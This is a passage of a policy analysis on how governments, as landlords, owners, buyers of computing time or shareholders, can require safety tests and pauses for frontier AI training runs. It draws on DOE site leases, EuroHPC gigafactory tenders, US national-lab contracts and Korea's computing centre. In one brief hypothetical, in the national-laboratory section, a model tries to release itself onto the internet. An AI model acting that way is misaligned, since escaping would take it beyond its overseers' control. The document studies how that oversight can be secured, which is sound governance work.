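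The Energy Department issued its first solicitation under the new policy that September, for Idaho National Laboratory. No department lease had yet tested the Biden terms. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* explains that the department offered about 100,000 acres but no access to its internal power network, its water rights or a fibre connection. Holland & Knight (2025) adds that the department offered no funding and wanted its rent mainly in cash. The department's bargaining position in Idaho was not especially strong, because a company that must find its own power and water can also look for land elsewhere. The department expected to choose several projects by mid-December 2025.

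The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) contains the most detailed public terms, which cover two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They show how a landlord can use ordinary property rights to support AI safety.

Officials could enter the property at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency, without reducing the rent. But the purpose of a visit had to be consistent with the tenant's permitted use. If training was a permitted use, officials could hardly rely on this clause to enter and stop it.

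The tenant also needed the department's written approval for any sublease, and the department could refuse for "any justifiable reason". If a developer wanted to lease a building from the main tenant, the department could require a direct safety agreement before approving the sublease. A developer that bought computing time as a service would probably not need a sublease, so it could avoid this check.

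Each bidder had to propose a security plan covering "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". The department could review security throughout the lease and demand further measures if it found a risk. If a significant risk remained, it could terminate the lease. The power to demand further measures is the closest equivalent to a halt right in these terms, because a pause might be one such measure. The power would clearly apply if thieves were about to steal a model's weights. It is doubtful that it would apply to a well-protected model with dangerous abilities, and a tenant would probably contest its use in that case.

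| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | Oak Ridge terms |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Government-approved standards, expressly covering model weights | A plan proposed by the bidder, with reviews during the lease |
| Testing models | A memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| Effects of models on national security | Recurring assessments | No requirement |
| Investors | Reporting and limits on security grounds | Checks for foreign influence throughout the lease |
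| Halting a run | No express right | No express right |

Some security terms therefore remained, but none that dealt with what a model could do. Security also counted for little in choosing the winning bidder. The security plan was one of seventeen elements in the project plan, which was one of the two least important selection factors. The most important were the return to the government and the bidder's finances.

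The rules on foreign influence were much stricter. Tenants had to give advance notice of nine kinds of event, including certain new investments and any change to the board. The department could exclude a person or company from the project, or terminate the lease if it couldn't reduce the risk enough, and tenants had no right to appeal its review decision. Private companies still submitted proposals. This suggests that developers will at least consider strict conditions that last for the whole lease, although they may accept limits on foreign investors more easily than interruptions to their work.

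The department could lend up to 80 per cent of the eligible costs of energy infrastructure, including infrastructure that supports data centres. But a project on leased federal land generally qualified for a loan guarantee only if it paid full market rent, entirely in cash. Lowering the rent in return for safety tests or free computing time might therefore make the project ineligible for the guarantee.

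### Paducah, Savannah River and Portsmouth

Developers will not build data centers at Oak Ridge for now. According to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, the Energy Department turned down the proposals in August 2026 so that it could concentrate on completing leases at two former uranium enrichment sites, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio.

The investment company Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, which is expected to be completed in 2031. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. The announcement covers jobs, electricity prices and the local grid but mentions no condition on the models that companies will train there.

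At Savannah River in South Carolina, the NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data centre. Any agreement depends on "safety and security evaluations". These are listed with permits and other federal approvals for a site that will also have its own power plant, so they probably concern the facility and not AI models. The purpose clause in the NNSA solicitation closely matches the one for Oak Ridge, which suggests the department used a common template.

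Portsmouth is an example of a long chain of contracts. OpenAI said it would take a 20-year lease on a campus built by Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Law360's *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reported that Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of about $250 billion to make the lease possible, and that the Commerce Secretary was helping to decide which AI company would receive the site's government-controlled power. Allocating that power gave the government a chance to demand safety terms directly from the AI developer. Once OpenAI has the power and a long lease, the government will have less to offer in exchange for new conditions. A guarantor would also have reason to oppose any halt that might leave it paying the rent.

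Pike County (2026) published draft terms for a separate local contract in November, for comment. They would exempt up to seventeen data centre buildings from property tax for fifteen years in return for payments totalling $1.5 billion. The county describes the campus as "at and around" the former uranium site. If some buildings are on private land, a condition in the federal lease might not cover a run in those buildings unless the parties extend it to the whole campus.

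Final leases can contain terms that aren't in the public documents. But at Oak Ridge, the department had planned to settle the grounds for termination, the tenant's reporting duties and the final security plan only after choosing a winner, when bidders would no longer be competing to accept its conditions.

### Why competition fades after the award

Oliver Williamson described this problem in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976). Harold Demsetz and other economists had argued that a city could control a local monopoly without a regulator by auctioning the right to run it. Bidders would compete to offer the lowest price, and the winner's contract would hold it to that price.

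Williamson examined Oakland, California's auction of a cable television franchise. Focus Cable won in 1970 by offering a basic service for $1.70 a month, about half the next-lowest bid. Most subscribers later chose a more expensive package whose price the companies had not competed on. Construction fell behind schedule, costs rose and fewer households subscribed than Focus had expected, so it asked for easier terms. The city renegotiated rather than cancel the franchise and hold another auction, which would have meant delay, a probable lawsuit and an argument over who owned the cables already installed.

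Williamson concluded that the auction had been competitive only until the city chose a winner. By the time problems appeared, the winner owned equipment that a rival would have to buy or duplicate, and its staff knew the system best. Officials who had chosen the company also had reason not to admit a mistake. A bidder could therefore profit from a low bid even if it doubted that it could deliver, because it could expect to renegotiate later.

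Williamson studied only one city, which may have been an unusually bad case, so his study can't establish how common the problem is. Mark Zupan (1989) compared renewals of cable franchises with new franchises and found that existing operators did not generally obtain easier terms. A company that wants franchises in other cities has a reputation to protect. The same would apply to the few firms able to build very large AI campuses, although a reputation for finishing on time might help them more than one for strict safety testing.

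For compute projects, the government should include the full halt and audit clauses in the invitation to bid and reject bidders that won't accept them. A promise to "agree a safety plan" after selection gives much weaker protection. The government can still withdraw until it signs, as the Energy Department did at Oak Ridge.

Williamson thought auctions worked better when a new operator could easily take over the equipment or bring its own, as an airline can when it takes over a route. An AI facility partly meets this condition, because an operator can move the racks of accelerators but not the power connection or cooling system. Public ownership of the site would therefore make an operator easier to replace, provided the government could find new machines quickly.

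### A halt clause for the example

Suppose the government includes the following clause in its invitation to bid for the 75,000-accelerator facility. The clause borrows the British distinction between emergencies caused by a breach and those that are nobody's fault.

1. The government may order the operator to pause a training run if the developer misses a safety test listed in the contract or the model fails one. It may also do so if the national safety institute certifies that it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger that the tests don't cover.
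2. The order must name the run and give the reason. The operator must save the model in its current state and stop the run within six hours. If it doesn't, the government may send in its own technicians at the operator's expense.
3. After a missed or failed test, the developer has fourteen days to correct the problem. The run may resume once the institute accepts the result. If the developer misses the deadline, the government may bar it from the facility.
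4. A pause based on the institute's suspicion ends after thirty days unless an independent panel extends it.
5. The government pays nothing for a pause that follows a missed or failed test. For a pause based on suspicion, it pays the operator €2.5 million a day, unless the panel finds that the developer concealed the danger.
6. The government may not lift a pause in return for cheaper computing time, jobs or any other benefit unrelated to safety.
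7. The operator must put matching terms in every customer's contract, including a promise not to claim damages when the operator obeys an order. The lenders must agree not to treat a pause as a default.

The daily payment covers about €1.7 million in lost hardware value and €0.8 million in interest, assuming the private partners need 8 per cent a year on their €3.5 billion. A thirty-day pause based on suspicion would cost the government €75 million. If the developer took the full fourteen days to correct a failed test, the private side would lose about €35 million, in addition to the cost of delaying the model.

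If the contract listed the test the developer skipped in the original example, officials could stop the run within hours and pay nothing. If the developer had only promised the test publicly, officials would have to persuade the institute that there was a serious danger, and then pay for each day of the pause. Bidders would therefore try to keep the contract's list of tests short, while the government should try to add every important test the developer has already promised.

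The restart rule would also be contentious. It keeps a run paused after a failed test until the institute approves the correction. This protects the public if the institute is slow, but developers would prefer an automatic restart after a few days without a decision. A reasonable compromise would keep the run paused but require the government to start paying compensation once the institute missed its deadline.

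### What the clause leaves open

A list of tests fixed at signing would soon be out of date, since a ten-year concession could outlast several generations of models. The government could reserve the power to change the list, but an unlimited power would let it impose almost any condition later, and lenders would object. A workable version might let the institute replace tests each year, as long as total testing time stayed below an agreed limit. If a new danger required much more testing, the two sides would have to renegotiate.

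The clause also gives the institute no right to see intermediate versions of the model or the developer's internal results. To see them, it would need a separate audit right that covers the developer.

The promise of compensation may also be hard to rely on. At Oak Ridge, any payment by the Energy Department under the lease would have depended on Congress providing the funds. If a safety ministry had no money set aside, it might hesitate to order a pause, and lenders would doubt that it could pay. If the government put €75 million into a reserve account at signing, that would cover one full pause based on suspicion.

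The clause also doesn't stop a developer from continuing the run elsewhere with a copy of the saved model. As with a grant condition, preventing this would require a promise from the developer itself and a way for the government to check that the developer kept it.

If the developer or the operator refuses to cooperate, the government, as landlord, can cut the power to the whole site. This may damage equipment, so officials would probably do it only in an extreme emergency. Ending the lease is slower and may not give the government the computers. The Oak Ridge terms let the government keep "structures or improvements" without paying for them, but racks that a tenant can disconnect and remove may not count as either. In that case, the operator could move its accelerators to another site and leave the government with an empty building and a power connection.

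## Owning the machines or buying their time

A government that buys the accelerators itself doesn't have to worry about a tenant removing them, and it can still have a research institution or a company run them. Alternatively, a government can buy some of the computing time on privately owned machines. The EU has for years owned supercomputers that others operate, but it has chosen to buy computing time for its planned AI gigafactories.

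### Supercomputers that the EU owns and others run

EuroHPC JU places its machines with institutions it calls hosting entities. Its *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) covers supercomputers built for AI. The joint undertaking buys and owns each machine, and a hosting entity operates it. EuroHPC JU ordered one such machine, HammerHAI, from the manufacturer HPE in March 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). HLRS, the University of Stuttgart's computing centre, will run it.

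Every host signs a standard agreement, and the joint undertaking's Governing Board must approve any deviation, so a host can't easily bargain for weaker terms. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2023) is an earlier model for mid-range machines that the joint undertaking owns together with member states. The EU pays up to 35 per cent of the purchase price and running costs, and receives a matching share of the computing time.

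The audit terms are broad. The joint undertaking can carry out technical and financial checks during the agreement or afterwards, using its own staff or outside experts, and the host must hand over any information they request. The host must also keep a traceable record of computing time, file an audit report every year and, on request, set up an audit procedure that covers users' identities and access. Inspectors can visit the site on seven days' notice.

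An inspector could use these powers to find out that one user had occupied most of the machine for three weeks. It would be harder to find out what that user's model could do, because the checks are meant to establish whether the host is meeting its obligations, and users don't sign the hosting agreement. The host must report incidents without delay, but only those that affect the use of the machine. These would include a power failure, but probably not a dangerous ability in a model that was training smoothly.

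One clause offers a way to reach developers by having the host and the joint undertaking jointly draft the terms that users must accept. These terms must be reasonable and apply to all users alike, and their stated purpose is security and data protection. The joint undertaking could propose adding a duty to share test results and accept a pause for any run above a set size. If the host agreed, the terms would bind every developer directly rather than through a chain of contracts.

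### Slow remedies for an owner

The hosting agreement contains no express right to stop a job. The joint undertaking decides who may use the EU's share of the computing time, but it must tell the host about changes at least fifteen working days before the period of use begins. It can therefore exclude a developer from the next period more easily than it can interrupt the developer's work in the current one.

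If the host breaks the agreement, the joint undertaking sends a formal notice, waits ten days for a reply, then sends a reminder and waits another ten. Before it cuts or recovers any payment, it must announce the measure and allow ten more days for comments. A host that never replied could therefore delay the measure for a month. For serious or repeated delays, the joint undertaking can claim damages of one-fifth of the cost of a computing hour for each hour of breach, up to €1 million a year. The hardware in the 75,000-accelerator example loses €1 million in value in about fourteen hours.

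The joint undertaking can terminate the agreement if the host commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within sixty days. It can then move the machine to a new host, and the old host must help, normally at its own expense. This is the power to exclude that Hart and Moore identified with ownership. It works slowly because termination normally takes effect only when the machine has left the host's site. An owner could use it against a host that kept ignoring safety rules, but a training run would probably finish before the termination took effect.

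These remedies suit a host that provides too little computing. The formula for damages doesn't fit well if a host provides too much by ignoring a request to halt.

The agreement also leaves the owner with less residual control than legal title suggests. Both parties must agree to any amendment, so the joint undertaking can't impose a new duty when it learns of a new danger. After five years, when the machine has lost its book value, the joint undertaking's share passes to the host. A public owner that wants to be able to respond to unforeseen dangers has to reserve that power when it hands over the machine.

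### Two options for the gigafactories

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), now in force as Regulation 2026/150, added Article 12b, which sets the terms for AI gigafactories. The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a facility's computing infrastructure, or promise to buy computing time of equal value. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution. A private consortium pays for everything else, including running costs.

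If the EU pays towards the hardware, the joint undertaking owns a corresponding part of it for at least five years from the start of operations. A substantial upgrade extends that period. When ownership passes to the consortium, the EU receives the remaining value of its part as computing time.

Owning a small part of a large cluster gives much less control than owning a whole supercomputer. Suppose the EU provided half of the €1 billion in the example. The joint undertaking would own about 16 per cent of the hardware, or some 12,000 of the 75,000 accelerators. If it managed to withdraw them in the middle of a run, the developer would lose some time, then restart from the last saved version on the other 63,000. The public side would have to pay €3.1 billion to own all the hardware.

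EuroHPC JU originally planned to let each consortium choose between public funding for hardware, paid at the start, and public purchases of computing time, paid over about five years. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) removed the choice and require every consortium to sell time. They describe the public role in this industry-led model as "limited to act as a strategic anchor customer".

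Buying computing time appeals to a treasury because the treasury pays only for the computing it receives and doesn't end up with ageing chips. The private partners carry more of the risk. In the example, they would have to raise the whole €4.5 billion and would receive the public €1 billion over five years. If they need a return of 8 per cent, twenty quarterly payments of €50 million are worth only about €820 million to them when the facility opens.

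### The public governance body

Each gigafactory must have a public governance body. According to EuroHPC JU, it will have one member from the European Commission and one from each national authority that takes part in the purchase. The consortium needs the body's explicit approval before it does any of three things:

- signing an access agreement with an entity from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security
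- making a substantial change to the facility's legal or financial structure or its control, such as a new ultimate owner or the removal of critical assets from the EU
- significantly changing the facility's strategic purpose.

These vetoes resemble those of a golden share, although they come from a regulation and a contract. They are also useful because they apply before the consortium signs.

Only the rule on access agreements is likely to affect a training run. If an American developer wanted to rent most of the facility for a frontier model, and the deal might raise security concerns, the body could refuse to approve it until the developer accepted independent tests and a right to pause. A European developer could train the same model without approval, because the rule depends on where the customer comes from rather than what the model might do. The rule also relies on the consortium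 to recognise that a deal might raise concerns, even though the consortium would lose rent if the body refused approval.

The other two rules would seldom help. A developer that skips a safety test in the middle of a run hasn't changed the facility's owner or its purpose. Article 12b also protects the consortium's "management and operational autonomy", which the consortium could cite against an official who tried to give orders about a particular job.

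Decisions about these bodies could also be too slow. The joint undertaking's Governing Board takes them, and each needs at least 75 per cent of all votes, with absent members' votes counted in the total. That rule is workable for a change of ownership, which takes months to arrange, but poorly suited to responding to a suspected danger.

### Screening every user

The gigafactory tender contains a strong right to restrict who may use a facility. The consortium must screen all end users, including those who rent from a cloud company that resells the facility's capacity. In an information session in June 2026, EuroHPC JU explained that users must come from the same countries as eligible bidders. Members of the OECD (mostly rich democracies) and countries with certain agreements with the EU qualify.

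Screening everyone who uses the building closes the gap that Executive Order 14141 left for developers renting from the winning bidder. But the European check covers identity and nationality, so a well-known company from an eligible country could pass it and then train an untested model.

The public governance body will regularly review which types of user a facility serves and how it screens them. The specifications provide only that the body "may suggest additional measures" if it finds the screening weak. The contract determines whether a consortium has to follow such a suggestion.

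Under the tender specifications, gigafactories are expected to sign up anchor customers, including the biggest cloud companies. These customers can keep operational autonomy over the capacity they rent and the services they sell. Their services may also be exempt from the tender's general sovereignty conditions, such as keeping data in the EU.

The reason is commercial. Open Future reports that the European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for about 65 per cent of European data centre demand by 2028. A facility that needs to fill two-thirds of its capacity may have few other customers of that size, so it can't risk losing them.

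The host still has some technical control over these customers. Its own staff, or those of the EU-controlled company that leads the consortium, must run the hardware, administer the core systems and manage privileged access, all within the EU. They could presumably disconnect a customer's whole block of machines. Their ability to see individual jobs on those machines, or to stop one without stopping the rest, would depend on how the customer had set up its software.

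### Whether the contract reaches a particular run

Article 12b requires the agreement for each gigafactory to provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" by the EU, to protect its strategic interests or security. A safety clause that creates a duty to test large models and a right to pause them could fit that description, at least where the danger involves weapons or cyberattacks.

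The tender puts the agreement into a framework contract, with a model in an annex. It lasts 78 months, and the public authorities sign separate purchase contracts under it. EuroHPC JU outlined the draft in June, and the outline has no term on testing a model during training, reporting a dangerous ability or pausing a run. Its security terms deal with hardware and data:

- The consortium may use the processors only in that gigafactory, and may not transfer them without the joint undertaking's agreement.
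- If the processors come from the United States, the consortium must comply with any American restrictions on their use.
- All data must stay within the EU.

The ban on transfers would stop a consortium from moving its accelerators abroad in response to a dispute, although a developer could still leave with a copy of its model. The rule on American processors could be more powerful. If the US government attached safety conditions to American chips, a European facility would have to obey them, even though the European authorities that pay for the computing had set none.

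The audit terms don't fill the gap. Each year the consortium must submit an audit report and data on how the EU's computing time was used, but these reveal little about private customers' runs. The joint undertaking also requires technical audits before it accepts a facility's first phase and again after the facility expands, to check that the promised equipment is in place and working.

A consortium accepts the model contract by submitting a bid. This follows Williamson's advice to settle terms while bidders are still competing, so the best time to add a safety clause was before the tender opened. The expansion will provide a second opportunity. For a smaller gigafactory, only about €200 million of a possible €1 billion in public money is firm. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget and on whether the consortium has met its obligations, and it will be paid through new purchase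 contracts. The authorities could offer those contracts only to consortia that accept testing and halt terms. A consortium that had planned its finances around the full amount would have good reason to agree, but it could fairly complain that it was not told of the condition when it bid.

### What a buyer of time controls

A government that buys computing time has full control only over how people use the hours it has bought. It can choose the users, require them to test their models, and withdraw hours from anyone who refuses. In the example, €1 billion equals about 32 per cent of the hardware cost, so it would buy the use of roughly 24,000 accelerators. A commercial developer could train on the remaining 51,000 without accepting any of those conditions.

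In the first contract for a smaller gigafactory, half of the public hours will go to finished services, such as access to existing models for public offices and small firms. That leaves the equivalent of about 12,000 accelerators for developers who want to train their own models. The consortium must make its best efforts to provide one undivided block of machines for an exceptionally large public job, but it doesn't have to guarantee one.

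A government buying compute time might also threaten to spend its money elsewhere. The contract could let it cancel its purchases if the consortium ignored a safety order. Most of the money would still be unpaid when training began, unlike with a construction grant. After three years, eight quarterly payments worth €400 million would remain.

The threat is weaker than it looks from that figure, because the consortium could sell the cancelled hours to somebody else. If the market price equalled the public price, the consortium would lose very little. The tender specifications ask for large volume discounts, so it might even earn more by selling the hours elsewhere. Once newer chips had halved the market value of an hour, cancelling €400 million of purchases would cost the consortium about €200 million, so a pause costing €100 million would be cheaper. The threat therefore gets stronger as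 the chips age, but by then developers are less likely to be using them for frontier models.

Lenders would worry more than these sums imply, because a right to cancel makes the public income less certain. They would probably insist on narrow grounds for cancelling and a long period to fix problems first.

### Where the tender stands

The tender opened on 30 July 2026, and bids were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets separate deadlines for the two sizes of facility. Bids for up to three large gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents when complete, were due on 3 December. Bids for four smaller ones are due by 4 February 2027, because some member states needed longer to approve their budgets.

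When EuroHPC JU changed the dates, it also discarded every draft and bid in its system, so consortia had to submit them again. It did not change the published terms.

### The American national laboratories

Contractors run sixteen of the US Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories, an arrangement that goes back to the Manhattan Project. The government owns the land, the buildings and most of the equipment, while a university, a company or a partnership employs the staff and manages the work. The department reimburses the contractor's costs and pays it a fee.

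The department's standard clauses for these contracts give it two powers that the European agreements lack. The first is the power to add to the list of departmental directives that a contractor must follow, without the contractor's consent. The department must first give notice, normally allowing the contractor thirty days to explain how the change would affect costs and schedules. If it decides to go ahead, it tells the contractor at least thirty days before the new rule applies. If officials became worried about a new AI capability, they could write a testing directive and have it in force within a few months.

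The second is a power to stop work. The contracting officer, who manages the contract, can order all or part of the work to stop if the contractor fails to correct a breach of health, safety or environmental rules. The officer can also stop work at any time if the contractor's conduct is causing substantial harm or imminent danger to workers, the public or the environment. Work resumes when the officer allows it, and the contractor can't claim damages, a higher fee or more time.

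The clause was written with radiation, chemicals and explosives in mind. A model about to release itself onto the internet might count as an imminent danger, but an official would struggle to say the same of a half-trained model whose developer had skipped a test. A directive could solve this by making the test a safety requirement, so that skipping it would itself be a breach.

Cost reimbursement makes these powers easier to use because a laboratory contractor still recovers most of its costs during a pause, whereas a commercial operator loses rent. The contractor therefore has little financial reason to resist, though officials have a reason to hesitate because the government pays for the idle time.

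Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, shows how expensive a broad stop can be. In July 2004 its director halted almost all work after two disks of classified data seemed to be missing and a laser had injured a student's eye. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. Some work took months to resume, and official estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. The order came from the contractor's own director, who had no tenants to compensate. He also had no quick way to tell which activities were unsafe, so he restricted nearly everything, as Railtrack did after the Hatfield rail crash.

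The department then opened the contract to competition for the first time. A new company took over in 2006, with the previous contractor, the University of California, as one of its partners. The buildings, the equipment and most of the staff stayed. Replacing the operator took almost two years, but the laboratory kept working throughout. The government could have expected far less continuity if a private company had owned the site.

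| | EuroHPC supercomputer | Gigafactory | US national laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machines | The joint undertaking, alone or with member states | The private consortium | Usually the Energy Department |
| What officials can see | Users and their computing time | Use of public hours, and types of other users | Most of the contractor's records |
| New duties after signing | Only if both sides agree | Through later purchase contracts | By directive, after notice |
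| Power to stop work | No express right | None in the published outline | Yes, for uncorrected breaches or imminent danger |

The joint undertaking and the Energy Department both own machines that others run, but only the department kept the right to issue new rules and stop the work, so ownership alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. The department could keep these rights partly because its contractors risk little of their own money. A company that had invested €3.5 billion would see the same clauses as inviting the public partner to demand better terms once the money was spent.

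### Solstice and Equinox

The laboratory model is changing as private companies help pay for the machines. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two AI systems, Solstice and Equinox, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, built with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Solstice is planned to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators and Equinox 10,000. Since one Blackwell chip does the work of more than two H100s, Solstice would have well over twice the computing capacity of the facility in the example.

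The announcement described a new kind of public-private partnership that includes industry investment, but it didn't state who would own the accelerators. Their location doesn't determine who owns them. Reuters reported that under a similar arrangement with the chip maker AMD at Oak Ridge, the department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power.

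If the companies own Solstice on similar terms, the department's position would be weaker than at an ordinary laboratory. Its directives and stop-work orders bind the contractor that runs Argonne. They would cover jobs that Argonne's staff manage, but they wouldn't automatically bind Oracle or a customer using Oracle's share remotely. The department would need to put the same clauses into its agreement with the companies, and could ask for them in return for the site and the electricity, preferably before the machines arrived.

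### An allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs through a joint project with private companies. He argues that such a project could be safer, more secure, more legitimate and less open to misuse than one led by a large technology company or a single state.

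The proposal would give governments more direct control over the developer. Public partners would take part in training the model, so they could require tests and order a pause. The developer also couldn't continue a halted run elsewhere if the project held the only copy of the model.

But the governments would then have their own reasons to keep going. Ministers who had promised voters and allies a powerful model might be as reluctant to pause its development as any company. USEC had a similar conflict of interest when it bought Russian uranium while selling its own enrichment. An independent safety body with the power to stop the project would matter more in a public partnership than in a private one, because an outside regulator would struggle to overrule several governments at once.

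Allies who share control must also agree on how many of them it takes to stop a training run. If any one partner can stop it, a pause is easy to obtain, but each partner can use its veto to bargain for jobs or computing time. If a pause needs a majority, a country that sees a danger first may have to persuade the others while training continues. Belfield presents the partnership alongside domestic regulation and international monitoring. The partnership would need both, because companies outside it could still train their own models.

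The most common practical objection is that governments build too slowly, and European experience supports it. EuroHPC JU chose the host for HammerHAI in December 2024 and signed the contract for the machine fifteen months later. The gigafactories have taken longer. The European Commission announced its plan for them in April 2025, and the joint undertaking hoped to open the tender in February 2026 but opened it at the end of July. A consortium that bids for a smaller facility in February 2027 will have up to eighteen months after signing to open the first phase, so the facility might start operating in late 2028 with 25,000 H100 equivalents. OpenAI's much larger Abilene campus takes about two years to build.

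The delays in the gigafactory programme are a reason to be careful about blaming public ownership for slow progress. The EU isn't buying these machines, but it still had to pass a regulation, coordinate national budgets and run a tender. Spending public money jointly takes up much of the time, even when a government only buys computing hours. An allied partnership would have more budgets to coordinate and would probably be slower still, unless one country paid for the first facility and the others joined later.

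Governments also lack people who know how to train frontier models. The national laboratories partly address this by employing scientists through contractors, which don't have to follow civil service pay scales. Their staff can run a very large computer, but few have trained a frontier model, and frontier AI companies can offer them shares as well as a salary. A partnership could borrow engineers from those companies, but it would still need officials who could judge the engineers' work. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that without such officials, the companies would make the real decisions, whoever owned the machines.

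## Equity stakes and shares that carry a veto

A government can also invest in the company that owns a computing facility in exchange for shares. The machines still belong to the company. The number of votes the government holds and any special rights attached to its shares determine what it can demand.

### What each size of stake allows

Company law gives shareholders more rights as their stake grows. The table compares these rights in unlisted companies in Britain and South Korea, leaving aside any agreements among shareholders.

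| Right | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the annual accounts and vote at meetings | Any voting share | Any voting share |
| Inspect the accounting books | No general right | 3 per cent |
| Make the company call a shareholders' meeting | 5 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Block a special resolution | More than 25 per cent of votes cast | More than a third of votes cast |
| Elect a director | More than half of votes cast | More than half of votes cast |
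| Remove a director | More than half of votes cast | Two-thirds of votes cast |
| Pass a special resolution | 75 per cent of votes cast | Two-thirds of votes cast |

A special resolution is a vote on a fundamental change, such as a merger, a change to the company's constitution or the sale of its main business. A shareholder who can defeat such a resolution alone has a blocking minority. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a simple majority of the shares can approve a merger or a charter change unless the charter requires a larger majority, so a shareholder with 30 per cent may be unable to block anything.

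Even a blocking minority wouldn't let a government stop a training run. Starting or stopping a run is ordinary business, which shareholders leave to the directors, who leave most of it to managers. A blocking minority is mainly useful for keeping the other shareholders from amending the company's constitution to remove rights the government already has.

A board seat lets the government learn more about the run, because directors see contracts, incident reports and plans that shareholders never receive. But the other directors can outvote a single public director, and every director owes a duty to the company, not to whoever appointed them. A civil servant on the board who learns that the developer has skipped a test may not be free to tell the ministry unless the company agreed to this in advance. If the government held a majority of the board seats, it could have the run interrupted, though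 the company might then owe its tenant damages.

Shareholders can add to these rights by agreement, promising the government regular information, a board seat regardless of the size of its stake, or a veto over listed decisions. In a special-purpose company with a handful of owners, this agreement usually matters more than the size of each owner's stake.

A government can buy votes cheaply in such companies because they borrow much of their money. Suppose the company behind the 75,000-accelerator facility borrows €3 billion of the €4.5 billion cost and raises the other €1.5 billion by selling shares. The government's €1 billion would then buy two-thirds of the votes, although it covers only 22 per cent of the cost. A little over €750 million would buy a majority. The private partners might refuse those terms. The government would also take more risk than its percentage of the cost implies,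 because shareholders in a failed company get nothing until the lenders are repaid.

### Shares in the facility or in the developer

A public shareholder in the facility company could find out how much the developer pays and what its contract allows, but not what the developer's model can do, because the company doesn't know that itself.

The most useful decision for such a shareholder to control is whether the company signs up a large customer, which is settled before the run. A right to approve every contract above a set size would give the shareholder leverage similar to what the EU's public governance bodies will have over some foreign customers.

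A stake in the developer carries votes in the company that controls the model, wherever the model is trained. The developer's managers couldn't escape a halt by moving the run to another site, because the same board would be in charge there. But developers cost far more than facilities. If a developer were worth €500 billion, the €1 billion that bought two-thirds of the facility company would buy 0.2 per cent of the developer. A government of ordinary means can therefore get many votes in the facility company, which knows little about the run, or almost none in the developer, which knows the most. To do better, it has to negotiate special rights or offer something other than money.

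### Korea's National AI Computing Center

South Korea is the clearest case of a government trying to control a computing facility through shares. In 2025 its science ministry invited companies to join a special-purpose company that would build a national AI centre outside the Seoul area. The original terms would have given the state control of the company with very little of the risk. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* reports that the public side would hold 51 per cent of the shares while investing no more than 200 billion won in a project costing several trillion. If the company closed, the private shareholders would have to buy the public shares back with interest.

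Nobody bid in May or when the ministry reopened the tender for twelve days in June. One industry insider complained that companies had to accept joint guarantees or liability for damages in a public-led project that was unlikely to make money.

The ministry relaunched the project in September with a public stake below 30 per cent and no buy-back clause. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* lists other concessions: two state-backed banks would take preferred shares, companies would get larger tax credits, and the centre no longer had to use Korean-designed chips for half its capacity by 2030. The private side would have full freedom over services and prices.

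The smaller stake also ruled out classifying the centre as a public institution and probably weakened public auditing. Korea's state audit office must check a company's accounts if the state or local governments own at least half of it, but can choose whether to do so if they own a smaller share.

A consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, was the only bidder. In May 2026 the ministry announced that it had signed an implementation agreement and a shareholders' agreement with the consortium. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*, the public side will provide 116 billion of the jointly owned company's 400 billion won in share capital, and the private side the rest. The jointly owned company will raise further funds to bring the total to 2.5 trillion won, and expects to have 15,000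 AI chips by 2028.

The public stake is therefore exactly 29 per cent. To block a special resolution under Korea's Commercial Act, the public shareholders would need more than a third of the votes cast, so they are about 4.3 percentage points short, or a little over 17 billion won. They could block one if fewer than 87 per cent of the shares voted, but that is unlikely in a company with so few owners. Their voting power may be lower than 29 per cent, because Korean companies can issue preferred shares without votes. The province of South Jeolla belongs to the winning consortium. If its shares count towards the private 71 per cent, it could vote with the ministry and perhaps take the public side past a third.

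The public shareholders have some rights that need only a small stake. They can inspect the accounting books, and a holder of 1 per cent can ask a court to stop a director's unlawful act if it threatens the company with irreparable damage. Neither right would help much against a tenant that had skipped a voluntary safety test.

Asia Business Daily's account of the announcement does not include the terms that would determine how much power the public side has. These include how many directors the public side appoints, which decisions need its consent, what information it receives, what votes the preferred shares carry, and how it is protected if the company issues more shares. The shareholders' agreement could contain a strong veto. In 2023 Korea's Supreme Court accepted that a company can give one investor a right of prior consent that other shareholders lack, if special circumstances justify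 it.

The ministry changed the stake, the buy-back clause, the chip requirement and the tax treatment all at once, so nobody can tell which change brought in Samsung SDS, or whether the earlier tenders failed because companies won't accept a public majority. The insider complained about liability and profit, not public votes. A 51 per cent public stake without the buy-back clause might have found a bidder.

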